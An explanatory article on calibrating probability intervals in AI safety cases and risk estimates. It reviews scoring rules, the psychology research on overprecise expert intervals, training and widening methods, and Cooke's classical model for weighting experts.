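# Calibration of probability intervals in AI safety cases and risk estimates

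## What it means for a probability interval to be calibrated

A probability interval is a range of values with a stated chance of containing the true value. For example, a forecaster who is 90% sure that next year's best score on a test will be between 60% and 80% has given a 90% interval. Forecasters are calibrated if, over many intervals, the true value falls inside 90% of their 90% intervals, half of their 50% intervals, and so on. Calibration matters in AI safety because people who assess AI systems increasingly express their judgements as numbers, and a decision to train or release a system may depend on those numbers.

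### Safety cases and risk estimates

Some of these numbers appear in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of the most capable AI systems could adopt them. In the paper, a safety case has a scope (which system, used by whom, with which safeguards), one or more objectives, an argument that the system meets them, and evidence for that argument. The paper sketches a case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. It argues that the system could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outsiders who attacked the system. In the sketch, "safe enough" means that the chance of the system causing an event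 with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10^-7 (one in ten million) a year. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

An analyst making a quantitative risk estimate, by contrast, estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety cases cannot replace such estimates, because safety cases are meant to argue that a system is acceptable, not to measure its risk. They recommend that developers use risk estimates as material for safety cases. They also criticize most published attempts to estimate risk for only measuring what a model can do. A capability score is one input to a risk estimate, but it leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom, and how successfully.

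Regulators have begun to ask AI companies for risk estimates. The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a company can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk they identify in a model. They may use words ("moderate", "critical") instead of numbers, but the Code's example of a fully numerical estimate is "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage", which gives ranges for both the probability and the financial damage. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that passes into a higher tier of risk, and may give a range of dates. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for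 uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which requires evidence about calibration, though the Code does not use that word.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the demand for risk modelling and estimation a major advance on current company practice. The forecasting part is still under discussion. The Commission's taskforce of signatories took it up at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also called for risk assessment requirements, listing them first among five principles for legislation on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Such a law would bind Anthropic.

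### Stated level, hit rate and coverage

In this section, the judge is whoever gives an interval, whether a person, a panel or a computer model. The stated level is the probability the judge gives that the interval contains the true value, for example 90%. The hit rate is the share of a set of intervals that contained the true value, which anyone can calculate once the true values are known. Coverage is the hit rate the same judge would have in the long run, over endlessly many intervals given in the same way. Nobody can observe coverage directly, but the hit rate is an estimate of it, subject to chance. A judge is calibrated if coverage equals the stated level.

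Suppose a judge gives twenty 90% intervals and 13 of them contain the answer, a hit rate of 65%. If the judge is calibrated, each interval has a 90% chance of a hit, so if the questions are also independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution with an average of 18. The chance of exactly 13 hits is 77,520 × 0.9^13 × 0.1^7, or about 0.0020, where 77,520 is the number of ways to choose which 13 of the 20 intervals are hits. The chance of 13 or fewer hits is about 0.0024. A calibrated judge would do this badly about once in 420 such tests, so it is reasonable to conclude that this judge is not calibrated. Sixteen hits would have been unremarkable, since a calibrated judge gets 16 or fewer about 13% of the time.

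The same 13 hits give only a rough estimate of the judge's actual coverage. A judge with 50% coverage would get 13 or more hits in about 13% of such tests, and a judge with 80% coverage would get 13 or fewer in about 9%. Twenty questions can therefore be enough to show that a judge is poorly calibrated, but estimating the judge's coverage precisely takes many more.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often are not. If all twenty intervals are for next year's scores on different AI tests, and progress is faster than the judge expected, most of the scores will overshoot together. In the extreme case, where either all twenty intervals contain the true answer or none do, a perfectly calibrated judge would have all twenty miss one time in ten. A run of misses on closely related questions is therefore weaker evidence of poor calibration than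 the binomial figure suggests, and a run of hits is weaker evidence of skill.

Judges whose intervals contain the truth less often than stated are giving intervals that are too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, describes overprecision as concentrating too much probability around a favoured answer relative to one's accuracy, and notes that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as half the time. An interval can miss because it is centred on a poor guess, which a judge cannot always avoid, but a judge whose best guesses are often far off can still be calibrated by giving wider intervals.

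Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overprecision from two other forms of overconfidence, overestimating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to others. These do not always occur together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. An engineer who ranks her judgement below her colleagues' may therefore still give intervals that are far too narrow.

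Coverage is measured for a particular judge on a particular set of questions. Suppose someone gives 90% intervals for 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the intervals contain the true value for 98 of the easy questions and 82 of the hard ones. The overall hit rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%, but the intervals were too wide for the easy questions and too narrow for the hard ones. If a decision depends on a hard question, the overall rate overstates how reliable the interval is. For someone reading an AI risk estimate, it is hard to say which past questions are similar enough to the present one to count.

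### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A statistician's confidence interval looks like a judge's interval, but its stated level describes the procedure that produced it. Suppose an AI model answers 140 of 200 test questions correctly, or 70%. If the questions are a random draw from a large pool, an analyst can compute a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76% for the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. If analysts repeatedly drew 200 questions and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share, which does not change between draws.

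A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the model's score on a new sample of 200 questions from the same pool. At the 95% level, it runs from about 61% to 79%. It is wider than the confidence interval because it accounts for random variation in the new sample as well as the analyst's uncertainty about the true share.

Now ask a judge for a 90% interval for the best score that any model will achieve on this test a year from now. There is no pool of next years from which to draw at random. The judge looks at past trends, thinks about what the leading companies are building, and writes down 78% to 95%. This is a subjective interval. No theorem connects the width of the range to the 90% attached to it, and whether this judge's 90% intervals have 90% coverage is something that one can learn only by collecting many of them and counting the hits. (Psychologists often call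 subjective intervals "confidence intervals" too, as Soll and colleagues do, which doesn't help.)

The coverage of a statistical interval matches the stated level only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. If the 200 test questions are easier than those users will ask, or if the model saw some of them in training, the interval from 63% to 76% may be a good range for the test pool but a bad one for the model's performance in use. An analyst who applies the interval to real-world performance is judging that results on the pool will carry over, and the 95% does not account for the chance that this judgement is wrong.

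### Why the hit rate is not enough

A judge who answers every question with "between zero and a trillion" will almost never miss, but the answers will be uninformative. Requiring a hit rate of exactly 90% does not solve the problem, because a judge can appear calibrated with ten useless intervals by giving absurdly wide ranges for nine questions and an absurdly narrow range that misses for the tenth.

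What is missing is informativeness, meaning how narrow the intervals are. The interval score combines it with accuracy in one number. For an interval from l to u with a stated level of 1 − a, the score is

S = (u − l) + (2/a) × (distance by which the truth falls outside)

and lower is better. The judge pays for the width of the interval in every case, and pays a penalty on top if the truth lies beyond either end. For a 90% interval a is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside costs 20. For a 50% interval it costs only 4, because someone who claims less certainty should pay less for a miss.

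Suppose the question is next year's best score on a test, and the answer turns out to be 72%. Four judges have given 90% intervals:

| Interval | Width | Distance outside | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 10 | 2 | 40 | 50 |
| 40% to 85% | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 65% to 80% | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The narrow miss scores slightly worse than the wide hit. If the answer had been 71%, the narrow interval would have missed by one point and scored 30, much better than the wide one. A miss can therefore score better than a hit under this rule. That seems right, because with a true value of 71%, a range of 60% to 70% would have been more useful to someone planning for next year than a range of 40% to 85%. The range from 0% to 100% scores worst, even though it could not miss.

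The multiplier 2/a gives judges their best expected score when they report the interval they believe. Suppose a judge raises the upper end of a 90% interval by one point. The extra width always adds 1 to the score, but it reduces the penalty by 20 if the truth lies above the interval. The judge should therefore keep raising the upper end as long as they think the chance of the truth lying above it is more than 1 in 20, or 5%. By the same reasoning, they should lower the bottom end until 5% of the probability is left below it. The result is an honest central 90% interval, with 5% on each side. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. With a smaller multiplier, judges would gain by giving intervals narrower than they believed in, and with a larger one, by giving wider intervals.

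The interval score is in the units of the question, so one question about euros of damage would outweigh a hundred about percentage points in the average unless the analyst first rescales them. A poor average may also come from either intervals that are too wide or intervals that miss the true value, so it makes sense to report the hit rate as well.

### A range for a quantity and a range for a chance

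Every interval so far has been a range for a quantity, such as a test score, a sum of money or a date, and someone can later check whether the true value fell inside it. But many of the numbers in AI risk assessment are probabilities.

Some probabilities concern a single event, for example that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid next year. A judge might give this a point probability, which is a single number such as 1%. Others are failure rates, the share of many similar trials in which something goes wrong, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a chatbot's filter. Judges often give a range for either kind, which is an interval on a probability. The Code's "X-Y%" is one, while the "X-Y EUR damage" beside it is an interval for a quantity.

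An interval for the probability of an event can't be scored as a hit or a miss by checking whether the event happened. Suppose a judge is 90% confident that the chance of AI systems causing some specified disaster is between 0.1% and 2% a year. At the end of the year the disaster has either happened or not, so the outcome, written as a probability, is 100% or 0%. Both figures fall outside the interval, so it can't be a hit. But if this counted as a miss, every such interval would miss, however good the judge, unless it included 0% or 100%. The judge's interval was for the chance of the disaster, which nobody observes.

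The outcome carries a little information. A year without the disaster has a probability of 99.9% if the true chance is 0.1%, and 98% if it is 2%. A quiet year therefore favours the bottom of the range over the top by a factor of only 1.02, and ten quiet years in a row by about 1.2. Even an estimate of 10% a year, far above the range, gives a quiet year a probability of 90%. A disaster in the first year would favour 2% over 0.1% by 20 to 1, but it would also favour 20% over 2% by 10 to 1. The whole range would then look too low, but it would not be proved wrong, since events with a chance of 2% do sometimes happen. The limit of 10^-7 in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is ten thousand times smaller than the bottom of this range, and a quiet year is even less help in telling such a chance apart from zero.

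An interval for a failure rate is easier to check when there are many trials. Suppose the same judge says that between 0.1% and 2% of harmful requests will get past a filter. Testers send 100,000 such requests and 900 get through, a rate of 0.9%. With that many trials, the observed rate is very close to the underlying one, so the analyst can count the interval as correct, much as with any other quantity. This works only if the test requests resemble the ones that real attackers will send. It does not work for a yearly chance of disaster, because there is only one trial a year and the systems change between trials.

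Weather forecasters also publish ranges of probability, such as a 10-20% chance of rain. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, Mitchell and Ferro study how to score these forecasts, assuming that the forecaster has an exact probability in mind but must publish one of a fixed set of ranges. The obvious method is to apply the Brier score to the middle of the range. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Mitchell and Ferro prove that scoring the middle of the range this way is proper only if all the ranges have the same width.

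Scoring a range by the Brier score of its midpoint can reward a forecaster for reporting a range she believes is wrong. Suppose that two neighbouring ranges are 12.5% to 25% and 25% to 50%, and that she believes the chance of rain is 27%. Her belief falls in the upper range, but 27% is closer to the midpoint of the lower range (18.75%) than to that of the upper range (37.5%), so she expects a better score from reporting the lower one. Subtracting a quarter of the squared width of the range from each score removes this incentive. The correction matters for risk assessment, where categories of likelihood often widen by factors of ten.

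The method does not work for "0.1% to 2% a year", though. Whoever wrote that range chose both ends freely and probably had no exact figure in mind, so the width reflects doubt about which figure to believe. More importantly, weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, so one can gather all the days on which they said "10-20%" and check whether it rained on 10% to 20% of them. There is no comparable set of years for checking an estimate of AI catastrophe. A company that wanted to follow the European Commission's wording and consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments would find no such history for a harm that has never occurred. It could still test how well its forecasters do when they give intervals for facts that can be looked up.

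## Quiz tests on students and IT professionals

Psychologists have run such tests as quizzes since the 1960s. The experimenter picks quantities that are on record but that few people know exactly, such as the population of a city or the revenue of a company. For each one, the participant gives the low and high ends of an interval at a stated confidence level, for example 90%. The experimenter then compares the share of intervals that contain the true value with that level.

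Many early experimenters asked for several points instead of two. Participants first gave a median, a value they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then gave a low value that they thought had only a 1% chance of being above the truth, and a high value that they thought had only a 1% chance of being below it. These two points, which psychologists call fractiles, enclose a 98% interval. The 25% and 75% fractiles enclose a 50% interval, so one set of answers tests a participant at two confidence levels.

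### The early experiments

Alpert and Raiffa (1969), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, used this method on students in Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), reports that the truth fell outside 46% of the students' 98% intervals. Another group gave 99.8% intervals and missed 40% of the time, compared with the 0.2% expected from a calibrated group. A third group, which gave the minimum and maximum possible values, missed 47% of the time.

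Alpert and Raiffa then gave three more groups ten questions, a long report on how they had done, and an exhortation to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" Ten new questions followed. The hit rates were:

| | 50% intervals, before | 50% intervals, after | 98% intervals, before | 98% intervals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, pooled | 33% | 44% | 61% | 77% |
| Third group | 36% | 43% | 79% | 91% |

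The feedback helped, but the true value fell outside even the third group's 98% intervals 9% of the time, when it should have done so only 2% of the time. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 50% of true values typically fell outside people's 98% intervals.

People gave intervals that were too narrow even when they had relevant data. In an experiment by Brown, 31 people forecast quantities such as the consumer price index, with years of past values in front of them. Their 98% intervals missed 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past values as their bounds.

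### Experts and novices

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether people do better on subjects they know well. In 2002, they gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and to 43 information technology (IT) professionals, most of them in California. Half of the questions were about the university, such as what share of its students were graduate students, and half were about the IT industry, such as how many personal computers manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2001. Each group therefore answered as experts on one half and as novices on the other. Within each half, ten questions asked for a percentage and ten for a quantity. Everyone gave 90% intervals and was told to expect about four misses in 40.

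They missed about 24 times in 40. On the percentage questions, people had a hit rate of 44% on their own field and 41% on the other group's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The IT professionals did somewhat better than the students on both subjects.

On the percentage questions, however, the experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which by itself would have raised their hit rate, but their intervals were also narrower, which lowered it. If an expert's midpoint errors and interval widths are both half the size of a novice's, the two have the same hit rate, but the expert's interval score is half as large (lower is better). An expert can therefore be just as overprecise as a novice and still give much more useful answers.

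Experts did modestly better on the quantity questions, with a hit rate of 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to the students, who gave narrower intervals than the professionals even on questions about the IT industry, which the students knew less about. The true values for those questions averaged over 27 billion, against about 12,000 for the university questions, and the researchers suspect that novices have trouble making their intervals wide enough for such large numbers. Estimates in euros of the damage from a large AI accident would involve numbers of similar size.

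In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to guess the results for the percentage questions. These students expected the university's students to get 7.3 hits out of 10 on questions about the university and 4.9 on questions about IT, and the professionals to get 4.7 and 7.8, which averages to a hit rate of about 75% for experts and 48% for novices. They were roughly right about novices and far too optimistic about experts, though they correctly expected experts to give narrower intervals with better midpoints. Someone who asks an expert for an interval is therefore likely to overestimate the chance that it contains the truth.

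The experts in this study knew their field but did not make such estimates for a living. Professionals who do also seem to be overprecise. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Russo and Schoemaker, in which the 90% and 95% intervals of professionals in advertising, oil and money management typically had hit rates of 40% to 60%. In another study, by Önkal and colleagues, professionals and amateurs forecast exchange rates a day and a week ahead. Their 90% intervals had hit rates between 40% and 56%, with no difference between the groups. A group of auditors did much better, with a hit rate of 93% for 98% intervals, but the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers.

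### How the form of the question changes the result

An 80% interval with equal chances of missing on either side is equivalent to two separate bounds, each with a 90% chance of being on the right side of the truth, but people do not treat them as the same. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for 80% intervals in both ways. According to the essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, by Mandelkern and a co-author, the intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% of the time when they gave separate bounds. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports Soll and Klayman's explanation that people draw on more evidence when they have to produce each bound separately.

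A bigger change is to let the experimenter choose the values and have the judge supply the probabilities. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards tested this in an experiment reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues. One group gave fractiles, and the true value fell outside its 98% intervals 34% of the time. Another group gave probabilities for five values of each quantity, answering questions such as "What is the probability that the population of Canada exceeded 25 million?" The 98% intervals derived from these answers missed the true value only 5% of the time.

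Haran tested a similar method in a dissertation. The experimenter divides all possible answers into bins, and the judge gives each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Intervals built from the bins contained the correct answer significantly more often than either 90% intervals or ranges between separate 5% and 95% points. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that participants were overconfident when they produced intervals, but the overconfidence nearly disappeared when they judged the probability that those same intervals contained the answer.

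People may not believe the stated confidence level of their own intervals. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked for 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain. The same participants later gave their intervals a much lower chance of containing the true value, for example 50%, which is close to the usual hit rate. Teigen and Jørgensen also found that people gave intervals of about the same width whatever level they were asked for, as Alpert and Raiffa's students had done. Anyone who receives a set of 90% intervals could therefore usefully ask the person who gave them how many will contain the true value.

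Mandelkern and the co-author take results like these as a reason to doubt that people are as overconfident as psychologists think. If the same person looks very overconfident under one method and much less so under another, the intervals may be a poor guide to what the person believes. This conclusion about beliefs is reasonable, but it does not help a decision maker who has only the interval. A commenter on the essay adds that most interval experiments do not reward honest answers. However, Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which offering course credit made no difference to the number of misses.

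### Are the questions fair?

People often complain that the questions in these quizzes are trivia and that some are tricky. Lichtenstein and colleagues accept that good calibration is impossible on a test with too many "deceptive" items, where most people's knowledge leads them to the wrong answer. For example, many people would place the origin of the potato in Ireland. If experimenters prefer questions with surprising answers, they will find overconfidence even in people who are calibrated on ordinary ones.

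Picking questions at random avoids this problem. Soll and colleagues asked 594 participants about everyday matters such as commuting times, household incomes and temperatures in randomly chosen large American cities. Participants gave a probability for each of several bins, or ranges of possible answers, and earned a bonus under a rule that rewarded honesty. They were still overprecise. On average, their confidence that the truth lay in the bins they thought most likely was about 10 percentage points too high.

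This 10-point gap is much smaller than the 50-point gap in the study by McKenzie and colleagues. Some of the difference may come from the fairer questions, but some probably comes from the bins, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It does show that trick questions do not fully explain overconfidence. Risk analysts also cannot always choose familiar questions. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) points out that analysts often ask experts about things beyond their daily experience, such as the failure of a reactor's containment vessel.

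### Why people make their intervals too narrow

The oldest explanation is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from a best guess and move outwards to find the ends of the interval, but stop too soon. This would explain why people do better when the experimenter supplies the values, since they then have no best guess to start from. By the same reasoning, people asked to give a probability for a supplied value should start from 50% and stay too close to it, and so be underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that Tversky and Kahneman found this, but that Pitz found overconfidence in the same kind of task.

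Yaniv and Foster proposed instead that people give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a house that sells for $525,000, after one person estimated $480,000 to $520,000 and another $200,000 to $800,000. Many people would prefer the first estimate even though it missed, and the interval score would also favour it. Yaniv and Foster add that people can see an interval's width immediately but may not learn whether it was right for years, so those who give intervals get more feedback on informativeness than on accuracy. But a wish to be informative cannot easily explain why Soll and colleagues found overprecision when they paid for honest probabilities.

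Juslin and colleagues argue that people's intervals are too narrow because they can remember only a few examples. Suppose a judge estimating the population of a city recalls three similar cities and gives the range from the smallest to the largest. If all four cities are random draws from the same group, the one being estimated is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last in size, so it falls inside the range only half the time. The judge would need to recall 19 cities for the range to contain the answer 90% of the time. The theory also explains the result of Winman, Hansson and Juslin, because the spread of a small sample is usually smaller than that of the whole group, but the share of the sample that falls inside a given interval is right on average. It explains Brown's experiment less well, because people there had the past values in front of them and still gave intervals that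 were too narrow.

Another possible cause is random error, which Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed can make people look overconfident even when their judgement is unbiased. Suppose that a judge's errors follow a normal curve, and that the judge makes half of the 90% intervals 50% too narrow and the rest 50% too wide. The average width is right, but the narrow intervals contain the true value 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%, because narrowing an interval loses more hits than widening it by the same amount gains. Soll and Klayman found that such variation contributes to overconfidence, but that the main cause is that people's intervals are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. Under the same normal curve, 90% intervals of that width would contain the true value about 49% of the time, which is close to what many experimenters find.

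An experiment by Soll and colleagues suggests that participants had a fair idea of how much the world varies but did not widen their estimates to allow for their own ignorance. Someone estimating the commuting time of a random worker in Philadelphia faces two kinds of uncertainty, because commuting times differ from worker to worker and the estimator does not know exactly how they are distributed. A calibrated estimator should therefore give a wider spread than the real one. Participants gave spreads about as wide as the real ones, or slightly narrower, as if they knew the distribution. When the experimenters told some of them the median, their estimates became more accurate but no narrower, and their overconfidence fell from about 11 points to 8.

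These explanations are compatible, and none accounts for every result. The differences matter to people who use expert intervals mainly because they suggest different remedies. For example, asking the judge to rate given values should help with anchoring and small samples, but it would not make anyone allow for ignorance they had not considered.

### Practice, training and widening

Weather forecasters are the best evidence that people can learn to give calibrated intervals. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, which Lichtenstein and colleagues review, forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature, and the hit rates were 73% and 79%. Forecasters make predictions every day and find out the next day whether they were right. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* contrasts such quick, clear feedback with the patchy, delayed feedback most people get. But in a study by Staël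 von Holstein, participants who forecast temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead were about as badly calibrated as Alpert and Raiffa's students.

Laboratory training usually helps, but intervals remain too narrow. Schaefer and Borcherding ran four sessions with extensive feedback, and misses with 98% intervals fell from 39% to 12%, still well above the expected 2%. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite a review of five studies of interval training, which all found improvement but never eliminated the bias. Instructions can even backfire. When Hession and McCarthy urged students to check that their 50% intervals captured half of the probability, most of those who changed their intervals made them narrower.

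It is also unclear whether training teaches people to judge their own knowledge or only to be less confident. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course taught them to start with very wide intervals, to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to compare their answer with a bet. For the bet, the analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out with the stated probability. An analyst who prefers the wheel should be less confident.

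All the test questions were about the populations of large cities. In one half, the analysts gave 90% intervals, and in the other they judged which of two cities was larger and stated their confidence. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, only 56% of the intervals contained the answer, but on the two-choice questions the analysts' confidence was 12 percentage points too low. After the course, their intervals were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident on the two-choice questions. Those who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The simplest explanation is that the course lowered everyone's confidence, which helps people who are overconfident but makes calibration worse for those who are not. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone is unlikely to explain why calibration improved on one task and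 worsened on the other. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), the benefits of an earlier course also carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others.

An analyst can instead widen experts' intervals afterwards. Clemen and Lichtendahl built a statistical model that uses an expert's past answers to estimate how far to shift and stretch new ones. For an expert whose 90% intervals had missed 18 times out of 26, the model turned a new interval of 572 to 865 into one of 2 to 1,490. The wider interval may accurately reflect what the expert knows, but it is not very informative. An old objection from the statistician Leonard Savage is that experts who suspect someone will adjust their answers may adjust them first. This starts what Savage called the "escalator to perdition", in which each side keeps adjusting for the other.

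Judges who widen their own intervals have a similar problem. If they have read that people's intervals are too narrow, they may already have allowed for it, and cannot tell how much more to add. One proposal is for the judge to write down a range that feels reasonable, without thinking about any probability level, and then stretch it by a fixed factor. If this natural range has the 33% coverage that Alpert and Raiffa found for 50% intervals, and errors follow a normal curve, the judge needs to make it about 1.5 times as wide to get a 50% interval, and then triple that width to get a 95% interval. For quantities that cannot be negative, the judge stretches the range on a logarithmic scale. A natural range of 20 to 45, which is 30 divided and multiplied by 1.5, becomes a 50% interval of about 16 to 55 and a 95% interval of about 5 to 186.

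The factor of 1.5 comes from students answering quiz questions, and it would make a weather forecaster's intervals too wide. To find the right factor for an expert, an analyst needs that expert's record on questions in the field they are advising on.

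## Expert panels tested on questions from their own field

A quiz on obscure facts may be a poor guide to how well experts estimate quantities they deal with at work. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Many of them follow this number closely. In 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011, each executive gave an expected return, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher. The low and high figures form an 80% interval. The actual return fell inside that interval in 36% of the 13,346 forecasts.

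The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual one-year returns was 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval that wide. About as many returns fell below the intervals (31%) as above them (33%), so general optimism does not explain the misses. In one survey, the researchers also asked how many years it takes to turn $1 into $1 million if it doubles every year. About half of the executives came within a year of the right answer, which is 20. Those who were further off were no more overprecise about the stock market, so poor numeracy does not seem to explain the misses either.

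This test is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because about 330 people forecast the same return each quarter and the one-year periods of successive surveys overlap. If all 13,346 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be 0.4 percentage points. Allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put it at 7.8 points, about the same as for 38 independent forecasts. The gap between 36% and 80% is still more than five times that standard error. A Japanese team later found the same 36% hit rate for chief executives' forecasts between 2000 and 2011.

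Engineers did no better in a test with a single outcome. *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) describes an experiment that Hynes and Vanmarcke published in 1976. Engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled extra soil onto an embankment north of Boston until it collapsed. Beforehand, seven acknowledged experts predicted how much soil this would take, and each gave a 50% interval. The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of soil was added. The experts' best guesses averaged 15.6 feet, which Christian considers good, but none of the seven intervals contained the answer. Only three experts gave a minimum and maximum that contained it.

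Seven independent 50% intervals would all miss only once in 128 tries, but a shared mistake about the strength of the ground could have made all seven miss. Members of the audience also gave predictions, and 16 of their 26 intervals contained the answer. Christian does not know why the audience did better. One embankment is not enough evidence to conclude that the experts were badly calibrated in general, or to decide which of them to trust next time. An analyst would need each expert's answers to many questions.

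### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed a procedure for testing experts on questions from their own field in the late 1980s, which they call the classical model. Analysts have used it in studies of nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. They ask experts two sets of questions. The questions of interest are those that a decision depends on and that nobody can answer from data. The seed questions are from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. The analyst scores the experts on the seed questions and uses the scores to weight their answers to the questions of interest.

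For every question, the expert gives three values: a 5% point, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a 95% point. These divide the possible answers into four bins. For a calibrated expert, the truth should fall into the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run. Suppose an expert has answered ten seed questions with these results:

| | Below the 5% point | 5% point to median | Median to 95% point | Above the 95% point |
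|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual number | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The analyst first measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones, using a quantity called relative information. If s is the actual share in a bin and p the expected share, the relative information is

I = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

This is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. Here it is 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45), or 0.311. The analyst multiplies it by 2N, where N is the number of questions, to get 6.22. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. There are three because the four counts must add up to N, so the first three determine the last. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution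 is at least as large as the observed value, which is about 0.10 for 6.22.

A score near 1 means the counts are about what one would expect from a calibrated expert, and a score near 0 means a calibrated expert would almost never do this badly. The score is not the probability that the expert is calibrated. It depends on the number of questions. An expert with the same shares over 20 questions would score 0.006, so one can only compare the scores of experts who answered the same number of questions.

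Only six of this expert's ten 90% intervals contained the truth. A calibrated expert would get six or fewer hits with a probability of only about 0.013, so a direct test of the hit rate is much harsher than the four-bin test. The direct test considers only the number of hits, while the four-bin test also checks whether the misses fall evenly on the low and high sides and whether the hits fall evenly on either side of the median. This expert had two misses on each side and three hits on each side of the median, so the whole discrepancy of 6.22 comes from the number of misses. Against a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom, which would be right for the hit rate alone, 6.22 gives a probability of 0.013. With the four-bin test's 3 degrees of freedom, the probability is higher because there are more ways for chance to produce a discrepancy that large.

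The chi-square distribution is also only a rough approximation with ten questions. Adding up the exact probabilities of all results at least as far from the expected shares as the observed one gives 0.06 instead of 0.10. The direct test is better for checking only whether 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, but the four-bin test is better at detecting bias. An expert whose ten intervals all contain the truth, but always below the median, gets a calibration score of about 0.001.

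The second score, information, measures how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than an even spread over a background range. For each question, the analyst sets this range to cover all the experts' answers with a little to spare. The formula is again relative information, with the expert's 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% in place of s, and each bin's share of the background range in place of p. If the range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

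An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Experts with calibration scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0001 and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3 would get weights of about 77%, 23% and 0.05%. The third expert is three times as informative as the first but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by much more than a factor of a few. In the usual version, the analyst also gives zero weight to experts below a calibration cutoff, chosen to give the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) notes that with such a cutoff, experts who want a high weight do best in the long run by reporting what they believe.

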